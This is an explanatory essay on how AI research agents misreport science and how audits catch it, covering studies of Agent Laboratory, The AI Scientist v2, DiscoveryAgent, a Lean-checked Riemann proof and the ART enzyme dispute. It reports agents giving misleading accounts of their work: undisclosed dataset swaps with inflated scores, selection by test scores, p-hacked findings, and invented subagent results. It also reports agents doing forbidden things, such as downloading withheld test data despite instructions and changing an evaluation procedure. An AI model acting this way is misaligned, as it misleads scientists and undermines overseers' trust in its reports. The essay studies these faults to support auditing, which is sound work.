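- **Selection after the fact:** trying several programs on the test set and reporting the winner.

### An invented task

The systems had to write a program that decides whether a string of symbols obeys a hidden rule. Each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A rule might be that the string contains exactly three squares.

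The researchers made this task up, so there were no published solutions for the language models to remember. This matters because models can answer from memory instead of from the data, as when agents named PECAM1 after someone had deleted it from the data. Inventing the task also let the researchers write the "best scores so far" themselves and mislabel a known share of the examples, so they knew the highest score to expect from an honest program. The disadvantage is that a system may handle real datasets in sensible ways that it can't apply to meaningless symbols.

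### Benchmarks, leakage and metrics

For the first fault, the researchers offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and asked each system to pick four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever order the list was in. The AI Scientist v2 favoured the easiest datasets when the prompt gave the best score so far for each dataset, with 47% of its choices coming from the easiest level. Without those scores the figure was 18%, close to the 20% that an even spread would give.

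The instructions may have encouraged this a little. They told the systems to justify their choices partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which is close to telling them to pick favourable datasets.

To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that applied the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

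Neither system leaked data in this sense in 20 runs. But in four of them, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% after replacing the dataset with a smaller sample or one it had generated itself. A generated dataset might not contain any flipped labels, and the final paper sometimes didn't mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

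The test can also miss leaks. Agent Laboratory scored below 54% in 7 of its 20 runs, where guessing would give 50%. A leak that raised one of those scores to 65% would have gone unnoticed.

For metric misuse, the researchers invented two measures that were equally reasonable. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to strings with more kinds of shape:

SWA = Σ *c*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is the number of different shapes in string *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the program classified it correctly and 0 if it didn't. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Suppose one string has four shapes and one colour, and another has one shape and four colours. A program that gets only the first one right scores 80% on shapes and 20% on colours.

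The researchers mislabelled some of the test strings to lower one of two measures, then recorded which measures each system reported. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the 10 where it was the lower of the two. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The logs showed that it chose a measure while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used others such as training loss.

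Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse. But there was little incentive for it, because the two measures differed by only 3 to 5 points when the researchers tested a simple program themselves.

### Reporting the lucky run

The evidence for the fourth fault is much stronger. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use an internal reward function to choose the best. Agent Laboratory scores each version between 0 and 1, while The AI Scientist v2 compares the versions and picks one. Both systems have access to the test results when they choose.

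Suppose a system writes five programs, each of which would classify 70% of new strings correctly. On a test set of 100 strings, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The programs might score 66%, 69%, 70%, 72% and 76%. If the reward function favours the highest test score, the paper will report 76% for a program that gets 70% right on anything new. On average, the best of five such programs would score about 75%, and the best of 20 about 78%. Nobody has to falsify anything for this to happen.

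Choosing the program by its validation score and then testing it once would avoid the problem, because luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test set. A larger test set also helps. With 10,000 strings, the best of five would gain only about half a point from luck. A system that shrinks its dataset to save time makes that gain larger.

To find out whether the reward functions relied on test scores, the researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects. Each set of five ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. They changed nothing else and ran the selection 10 times per project with each set of scores.

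| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

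About half the time, The AI Scientist v2 picked a program that did badly in training and validation but very well on the test set, a pattern that should arouse suspicion. One could defend avoiding a program that does well in training but badly on the test set, since it may have memorised its training data.

Reversing the test scores is a counterfactual edit, and it gives a top-down explanation of the choice. The researchers changed one input in each case and the choices changed, so they didn't need the models' activations to show that test scores influenced the reward functions, or that the reference scores had drawn The AI Scientist v2 towards easy datasets. Reading a single paper might well have given the opposite impression, because the systems had to justify their choice of datasets and are unlikely to have said that they chose a dataset because it was near the top of the list.

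These experiments establish what the systems tend to do. They don't show how much luck inflated any particular published score.

### What logs and code reveal

The researchers also tested whether a reader could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each project had the fault, first showing it only the paper and then the paper, logs and code. Both times, they gave the model rules about what to look for.

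They scored it by accuracy and by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged projects that have the fault) with recall *R* (the share of faulty projects that the model flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, paper alone | F1, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
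| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of about 0.50, so the paper alone was nearly useless. But flagging every project would give an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks.

With the logs and code, the model still flagged 30% of the sound projects. At these rates, if 10 of 100 submitted papers had a particular fault, it would flag about 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 without it.

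Code should help most with finding leakage, because it shows the line that mixes test data into the training set. Logs should help most with finding selection, because they list the runs left out of the paper. The experiment can't separate the effect of code from that of logs, since the model always received both together.

The leakage result is also partly due to the study's design. Natural leaks were rare or absent, so the researchers inserted them by hand, and they describe changing the code and the logs. If they left the papers unchanged, nobody could have found those leaks by reading the papers alone. The published prompt for detecting selection after the fact ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying mistake. If the model received that version, it may have been worse at detecting selection after the fact than it could have been.

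*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* concludes from the study that logs and code were necessary to detect the problems. That is slightly too strong for benchmark choice, where the model did a little better than chance without logs or code, presumably because a paper names the datasets it used.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, gives a good example from ordinary science. One of the papers described a model that predicts links in a molecular network, and an AI reviewer flagged possible leakage. An expert confirmed from the code that the network given to the model already contained the links it was supposed to predict. The manuscript didn't disclose this. The expert also found a problem that the AI reviewer had missed, which was that another part of the program used test scores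 to choose between models even though it had a validation set.

### Newer agents

The two systems are now old, and findings about agents don't always hold for newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated an experiment in which agents with pro- or anti-immigration personas reported results that suited their politics. They found the same effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

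*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 tests. It reuses the symbol task with mislabelled data and counts a test accuracy well above 70% as fabrication unless the system explains it. It also counts undisclosed use of test labels to choose a model as fabrication.

Selection of results, at least, is still a problem. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". An agent that fixed its analysis in advance would report a significant result (*p* ≤ 0.05) about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

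The rates are less surprising given how much choice the agents had. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. If those 18 measurements were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60,

and the agents could also choose subgroups and statistical adjustments.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to measure selection in a particular analysis. They run the agent's finished code on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets by whether the result is at least as strong as the original. Then they restart the agent on subsets of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected *p*-value is

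*p* × P(agent chooses this analysis | result at least as strong) / P(agent chooses this analysis).

In one test, GPT-6-Luna studied whether immigration reduces support for welfare. It described running further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". A close reader of its log could have noticed the contradiction, but the replays measured how much it mattered. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 replays where the result was at least as strong, and in 32 of 500 where it was weaker. The correction raised *p* from 0.012 to 0.030, but the finding stayed significant.

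Replays are slow. An analysis of minimum wages used 3,000 of them, and in some experiments the agent spent up to 157,000 times as long choosing an analysis as its code took to run. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers added a modest real effect to the simulated trials, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance.

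AI agents don't always favour results that look good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on each. Beforehand, 7 of 11 collaborators expected it to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. The researchers read the raw logs and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to reach a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative ones. Subagents working for the main agent invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Even so, one of the experts who graded the papers thought the results came from "post hoc choices". With only two projects, it is hard to know how typical this was.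 Nobody had asked the agents for one compelling finding, which may also explain much of the difference.

### What authors should submit

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system has written. The case for this seems strong for detecting leakage and undisclosed changes to the data, and an honest author could send the existing files with little effort. The author would have to check them for credentials first, since one of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had saved an access token in its repository.

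The requirement would be less effective against selective reporting. An author could run a system ten times and submit only the log of the best run, which would be complete but contain no record of the other nine. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can do the same with whole papers by submitting many and reporting only the acceptances. Authors can also edit logs, as the researchers did to create their examples of leakage.

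*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that releasing code and results doesn't show whether the experiment could have disproved the hypothesis. The steps that current systems most often omit are checking that an experiment is large enough to detect an effect, registering the main comparison in advance, and listing every test they tried. A full log can supply the list afterwards, but the first two steps have to happen before the experiment.

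Developers can make AI-written papers easier to check by building research systems that link each claim to its evidence as they work. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, XCIENTIST. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims did not match their sources, code or experiments, depending on the task and the kind of evidence, and three other systems did worse on every comparison.

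*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for the life sciences, considers logging every interaction neither practical nor necessary. It recommends that researchers instead state which models they used, for what purposes, how they verified the output and where they applied their own judgement.

Journals already ask whether researchers used AI, but not which of their choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help people decide what to study. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly argues that a brief statement can satisfy a journal's policy while giving readers little information about how the researchers used the tool. Settling what the record should contain may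 take a while, because scientists agree that they should disclose AI use but disagree about which contributions count, according to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*.

A decision record could cover what an agent's log leaves out, such as a conversation in which a chatbot talked a biologist out of one project and into another. Writing the record at the time of the decision should also make it harder to invent a rationale later. But people can record only the influences they notice. A user of Agent Laboratory would probably have written that the system selected four suitable datasets. It took about a thousand runs to establish that the system mostly picked the first four.

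Researchers can catch some of these faults without any record of the work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which reports that its own system changed the evaluation procedure on some runs, recommends choosing an additional set of tests before the search begins and not using them during the search. A chemist could hold back a few hundred measured compounds until her agent has settled on a model, then score the model on them once. If its accuracy is well below the figure the agent reported, she shouldn't rely on that figure, even if she never finds out which fault produced it.

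## Using audit agents to check claims against the record

Luo and colleagues found that a language model catches more faults in AI-written papers when it can also read the logs and code. But a long project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code, and few scientists will read them all before deciding what to do next. They could instead have another agent search the record and answer their questions about it.

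*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent designed with this in mind. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, usually testing one hypothesis in each. A language model called the director divides the work into queries, such as a request to fit a model or look up a statistic, and other agents carry them out and report back. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or let the system choose it.

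### Checkpoints and audit agents

After each query, DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far, the running report and the settings, along with a readable copy of the query and its result. It keeps its code in Git, which stores successive versions of files, and labels each version with the round and query it came from. A scientist who doubts a number from round 7 can look up what the agents had written by then and what the code looked like, and can restart the project from that point.

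An audit agent is a language model with tools for searching these files, and it takes no part in the research. In its read-only mode it can't edit files or fetch web pages. Scientists can ask it which analysis supports a claim, where the code implements a method or why the system made a decision. In its other mode it can also run code to reproduce a result or try a further analysis, and it saves its work in a separate folder.

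The audit agent's answers about why the system did something deserve the most caution. They rely on reasons the research agents wrote down, which can leave out what really drove a decision. The record is much better evidence of which code ran and what it returned.

Suppose DiscoveryAgent reports that its program classifies 86% of stars correctly. A scientist might want to know three things:

- **Does the claim match the record?** The logs might say 76%.
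- **Was the method sound?** The logs might say 86%, but the system might have tested the program on stars it had learned from.
- **Is the conclusion true?** Even after a fair test, the program might do worse on stars from another telescope.

An audit agent can answer the question about the record by finding the right file. To judge the method, it also has to know what a sound method would be. Searching the files can't show how the program performs on stars that nobody has tried it on.

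### Altering the claims

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real report, so Queen and colleagues tested audit agents by inserting errors. Programmers sometimes check their tests this way. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends deliberately breaking code, for example by changing a < to a >, to see whether any test fails.

Queen and colleagues compared DiscoveryAgent with two other systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. One was a coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue. The other was Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (2025) credits the system with seven discoveries in fields such as neuroscience and materials science.

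They took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this five times per system, with a new set of 25 each time. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size. Others removed a stated limitation, exaggerated an effect or added a validation step that never happened. An auditor then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. Claude models had inserted the errors, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 models as auditors.

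The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, achieved an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records. For comparison, an auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one unaltered claim would score 0.96. Scores were lower with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and weaker auditors lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's.

When the researchers gave the auditor the reports without any records, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged every claim would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, the same as flagging every project in Luo and colleagues' test.

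Any auditor that rarely flags claims will have a low F1, so a score of 0.268 doesn't show that this auditor was worse than guessing at telling altered claims from unaltered ones. The score means it found about 4 of the 25 altered claims if all its flags were right, and about 5 if half of them were. Someone who has only the report usually can't tell that a figure was originally lower, so "uncertain" is often the best answer, but it earned no credit here.

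So report-only audits find few errors of this kind, as one would expect. The result also means that 0.965 beats a trivial strategy by less than the comparison with 0.268 suggests, though it is still a very good score.

An auditor this accurate could still raise many false alarms on real reports, where far fewer than half the claims may be wrong. Suppose it catches 96% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 4% of right ones. In a report with 2 wrong claims out of 50, it would flag about 2 wrong claims and 2 right ones. The scientist would then have about four claims to check instead of fifty, but shouldn't assume that a flagged claim is wrong. For this reason, Dong (2026) argues in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* that nobody should quote an auditor's catch rate without its false alarm rate.

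### What the auditors missed

Kosmos's report gave the share of the data that included measurements in a particular band of light, and one alteration raised this figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught it. The dataset summary only pointed to the file containing the true figure, and half the auditors apparently never checked that file.

The coding agent's report originally warned that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which can make a model that scored well by luck look better than it is. The researchers deleted this warning, and all three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the record, but it was scattered across separate experiments. A missing warning is probably also harder to notice than a wrong number, because an auditor has to work out that the warning was needed.

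These examples support Queen and colleagues' conclusion that evidence must be easy to find as well as recorded. The comparison between systems is less clear, because each system's claims came from its own report and some systems' claims may have been easier to check. The researchers therefore had language models rate the difficulty of each alteration without telling them which system it came from. The auditors still found more of the errors in DiscoveryAgent's claims than in claims of similar difficulty from the other systems.

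Even so, Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent, designed the test and chose the competitors. They also didn't test the parts of their system separately, which they say would have cost too much, so it is hard to know which features of the record helped. They have published their code, and an independent replication would be valuable.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to catch. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. The claims came from 18 of the agent-written follow-up papers that Welleck described, most of which had failed an integrity check. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

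Searching the files for the reported number missed 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. A real accuracy score from the wrong run will be in the record, probably with a label that looks nearly right, whereas an invented figure may not appear there at all. Queen and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with the coding agent, whose summaries mixed scores from different versions of its model. Auditors caught inflated scores in only 7 of 9 audits.

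Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number only if the surrounding text also points to the right source. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. A language model given the same evidence certified more of the correct claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. The program could certify only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were correct. A scientist should therefore treat "not verified" as a reason to look more closely, not as evidence that the number is wrong.

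Another problem with inserting errors is that the researchers have to assume the unaltered claims are right. If DiscoveryAgent had made its own mistake in one of them, an auditor that flagged it would have lost a point. This happened in one of Dong's studies, where a model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly correct items. Dong read the flags and found that 8 were for real defects in the test materials.

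### A test with eight people

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. They took an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting how mutations affect proteins and had audit agents write a paper about it. Language models suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The researchers removed duplicates and any that would be easy or almost impossible to find in the time available, then inserted the remaining 36.

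Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | With an audit agent | Paper and code only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 33 | 21 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 14 (42.4%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Inserted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |

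According to the paper's abstract, scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors (3.50 versus 0.25). According to its introduction, the proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high (42.4% versus 4.8%).

Both ratios depend on a single error that one person found without an audit agent. If one more of the 21 findings from the group without an agent had matched an inserted error, both ratios would have halved, from 14 to 7 and from 9 to about 4.5.

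Eight people can still provide some evidence of a difference. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if everyone with an audit agent found more inserted errors than everyone without one, that result would occur by chance only 1 time in 70. But the study, which Queen and colleagues call preliminary, can't reliably estimate how large the difference is.

The study also can't show that DiscoveryAgent's records were responsible for the result, because the groups differed both in whether they had the checkpoints and in whether they had AI help. Reviewers with an ordinary coding agent and the same code might have done just as well. Including a third group with that agent and code would have made the study much more informative.

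"Valid" is also a bit misleading, since it means only that the error was one of the 36. The other 39 findings may include real faults in the paper that neither group got credit for.

Reviewers with audit agents still missed most of the errors, finding an average of 3.5 out of 36. They also had to check what the agent told them. In one session, an audit agent reported a numerical error, and the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the original number. The agent had confused two different quantities, and it withdrew the objection.

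### The downloaded test data

Both experiments measured whether people or models could find claims that misrepresented the record. They didn't measure how well audits detect unsound methods, but an event during the protein project is relevant to that question.

DiscoveryAgent was building a program to predict the effects of mutations for ProteinGym, a benchmark based on laboratory measurements. The researchers had withheld some measurements to test the final program and had told DiscoveryAgent not to download test data. An audit agent found that the program was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the withheld data and identified the round when this happened.

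Even if the report described the program's score accurately, the score was worthless as a measure of how well the program predicts new mutations. In this case the record showed that the method was bad, though the report's claim may well have matched the record.

The researchers restarted the run from the checkpoint at the end of round 5. They blocked known sources of ProteinGym results and restricted the system's access to files outside its workspace. Further audits found no sign that the system had used test data again. The program from the new run came third out of 113 methods on the withheld measurements.

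This is probably the best evidence in the paper that audits are useful, because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers could correct it without starting again. But it is one case, and nobody knows how many similar faults the audits missed. Blocking known sources doesn't stop an agent from finding an unknown one. DiscoveryAgent's records may not have been essential either, since the researchers also found that Kosmos had retrieved ProteinGym answers from the internet, and they excluded it from the comparison.

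### Accurate reports of bad work

An agent can report its work accurately even if the work was bad. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied sometimes failed to revise a belief after contradictory results. An accurate report of such a run would pass any check against the record.

Dong measured how much a check against the record can miss, using small scientific programs that each had an output log, a results file and a report. In 49 cases, Dong made these files disagree. In another 25, Dong wrote the same wrong result into all of them, sometimes making it 1,000 times too large. An automatic check that traced each number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors.

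A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been. In one case it calculated that a quantity should be 1 when every file gave it as 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were correct but rested on faulty calculations. These programs were small enough to work through by hand, and Dong doesn't claim that the approach would work on large ones.

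When the record is too long to work through, an auditor can rerun the code instead. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that reruns the code behind finished papers and compares the new score with the reported one. The audit also uses language models to look for code that breaks the rules of the task, such as answers written directly into the program. But if the code implements an unsound method correctly, it will produce the same unsound result every time.

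DiscoveryAgent did this in a project on the genetics of immune cells. To identify paralogs (genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene), it grouped genes by the first letters of their names. This put all the genes beginning with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense. An audit agent found the mistake after the project, and the mistake undermined that round's conclusion. The code had done what DiscoveryAgent intended, so a rerun would have reproduced the result.

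In the same project, DiscoveryAgent found that "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and also influence many, were unusually likely to be suitable drug targets. These genes may look like better targets because scientists have more information about them. When the researchers had an audit agent repeat the analysis and account for how well documented each gene was, the association mostly weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. The original record contained nothing to contradict the stronger claim, because DiscoveryAgent's analysis had not addressed the possible effect of documentation.

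These examples show that audit agents can help people find unsound methods, but they don't provide a success rate. Measuring one would require testing the agents on projects whose methodological faults experts had already identified. The examples also suggest that the scientist's own knowledge matters, because someone has to wonder whether a gene's name is evidence of its ancestry.

A conclusion can be false even when the method seems sound. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for how well scientists have controlled the role of AI in their results. At the highest level, the files and prompts are public, an independent agent has regenerated the analysis, and several independent researchers have confirmed that they could too. Barnes states explicitly that even this level is not meant to confirm that the results describe reality. If the original measurements were biased, everyone who repeats the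 analysis will get the same biased answer.

Queen and colleagues did check some conclusions directly. They tested DiscoveryAgent's star classifier on withheld stars, where its accuracy averaged 86.2% across the seven types, compared with 83.6% for a model that used expert-designed features. This result check would be just as informative if DiscoveryAgent had kept no records, provided the system hadn't seen the test stars.

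No such test was available for the most interesting claims about relay genes. The researchers used audit agents to narrow 82 relay genes linked to autoimmune disease to four that scientists know little about, and proposed what those genes might do in immune cells. They say the genes' contribution to disease has yet to be established. Establishing it will take laboratory experiments, which DiscoveryAgent can't perform.

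## A computer-checked proof and a disputed biology finding

Sometimes checking the result is enough. This was the case in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system in viruses. Nobody seems to doubt that the pattern they reported exists, but biologists have disputed how Claude found it, and checking the result can't settle that dispute.

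### What Lean checked

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the claim that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If true, it gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language, but no paper. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, is even, a person has to supply a number whose double is the sum. If they supply *m* + *n*, Lean can confirm that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) from an already proved law of arithmetic. If they supply *mn* by mistake, the two sides don't match and Lean rejects the proof. Lean would also have rejected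 Claude's earlier answer to the Putnam problem, which used "careful examination" in place of an argument.

The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Volunteers had worked through four questions that, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

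1. **Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
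4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because Lean lets users add axioms, so a file that assumed the Riemann hypothesis would also compile. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein also confirmed a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, which appeared on 25 November.

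None of these checks used Claude's written reasoning, its activations or a record of its work. The proof would be just as valid if Claude got a key idea from a lucky guess, a hint from Alpöge or a bad argument that happened to lead to a correct conclusion.

Proofs in ordinary prose don't have this advantage. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. They had to follow the argument to find those problems, and finding none would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a certificate from Lean.

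### What people still have to check and explain

Lean can't tell whether a theorem means what mathematicians intend it to mean. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder at 1.

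A mistake in this sort of detail could make a theorem worthless. If someone had accidentally defined *ζ* so that it had only trivial zeros, the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. There is good reason to think this didn't happen. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that formally stated the hypothesis and used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a known result. Wrong definitions would probably have made that proof difficult. The statement also predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

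A computer can also check a proof that nobody understands. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In Torres's summary of the reactions, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years to distil the ideas. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers. The second version was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms, but it didn't prove any of them outright.

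Mathematicians want to understand the proof partly because its ideas may help with other problems. But someone could understand every step and still learn nothing about how Claude found the proof, including what it tried first and why it gave up on other approaches.

After Claude produced an earlier, smaller result about the zeta function, Anthropic had people work on understanding it and checking it at the same time. Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied how Claude's argument related to previous work, while Claude and another employee wrote a version for Lean to check. Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof took about a day, but people have barely begun to understand it.

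Lean also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Kakaes describes months of repeated work guided by an expert, in contrast to a set of OpenAI results that mostly came from a single prompt. This difference may matter to historians, but it doesn't affect the truth of the theorem.

### The enzyme system

Claude's contribution was a large part of what Anthropic announced about the enzyme system. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

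The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), from the Chinese broadcaster CNR, adds that the agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before submitting the system for human review.

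Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It combines the enzyme, which scientists already knew about, with a partner gene and the repeats, which are each about 200 DNA letters long. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats, and it later became the basis of a gene-editing tool.

The resemblance may not mean much. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs during infection, so the repeats probably have some function. But nobody has shown that ART edits genes, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes a concession in the technical report that the authors "have not shown that the RT is active". Anthropic's page, revised on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

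Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. His team had come across these enzymes in 2022, had known about the repeats for more than a year and had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons". They hadn't published any of this, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information.

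Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since a literature search can't find unpublished work.

Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but Recul reports that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and accepted that he couldn't show that it had. By October, he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has stopped using Claude anyway.

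Anthropic's documents partly support the suggestion about human direction. According to its announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Both accounts can be true if the discovery was complete before the second phase began.

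Even the initial prompt contained some expertise. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that reverse transcriptases in bacteria and similar organisms often occur alongside a partner protein and RNAs that don't code for proteins. Telling agents to look at these enzymes therefore already points them towards the kind of place where a system like ART would be.

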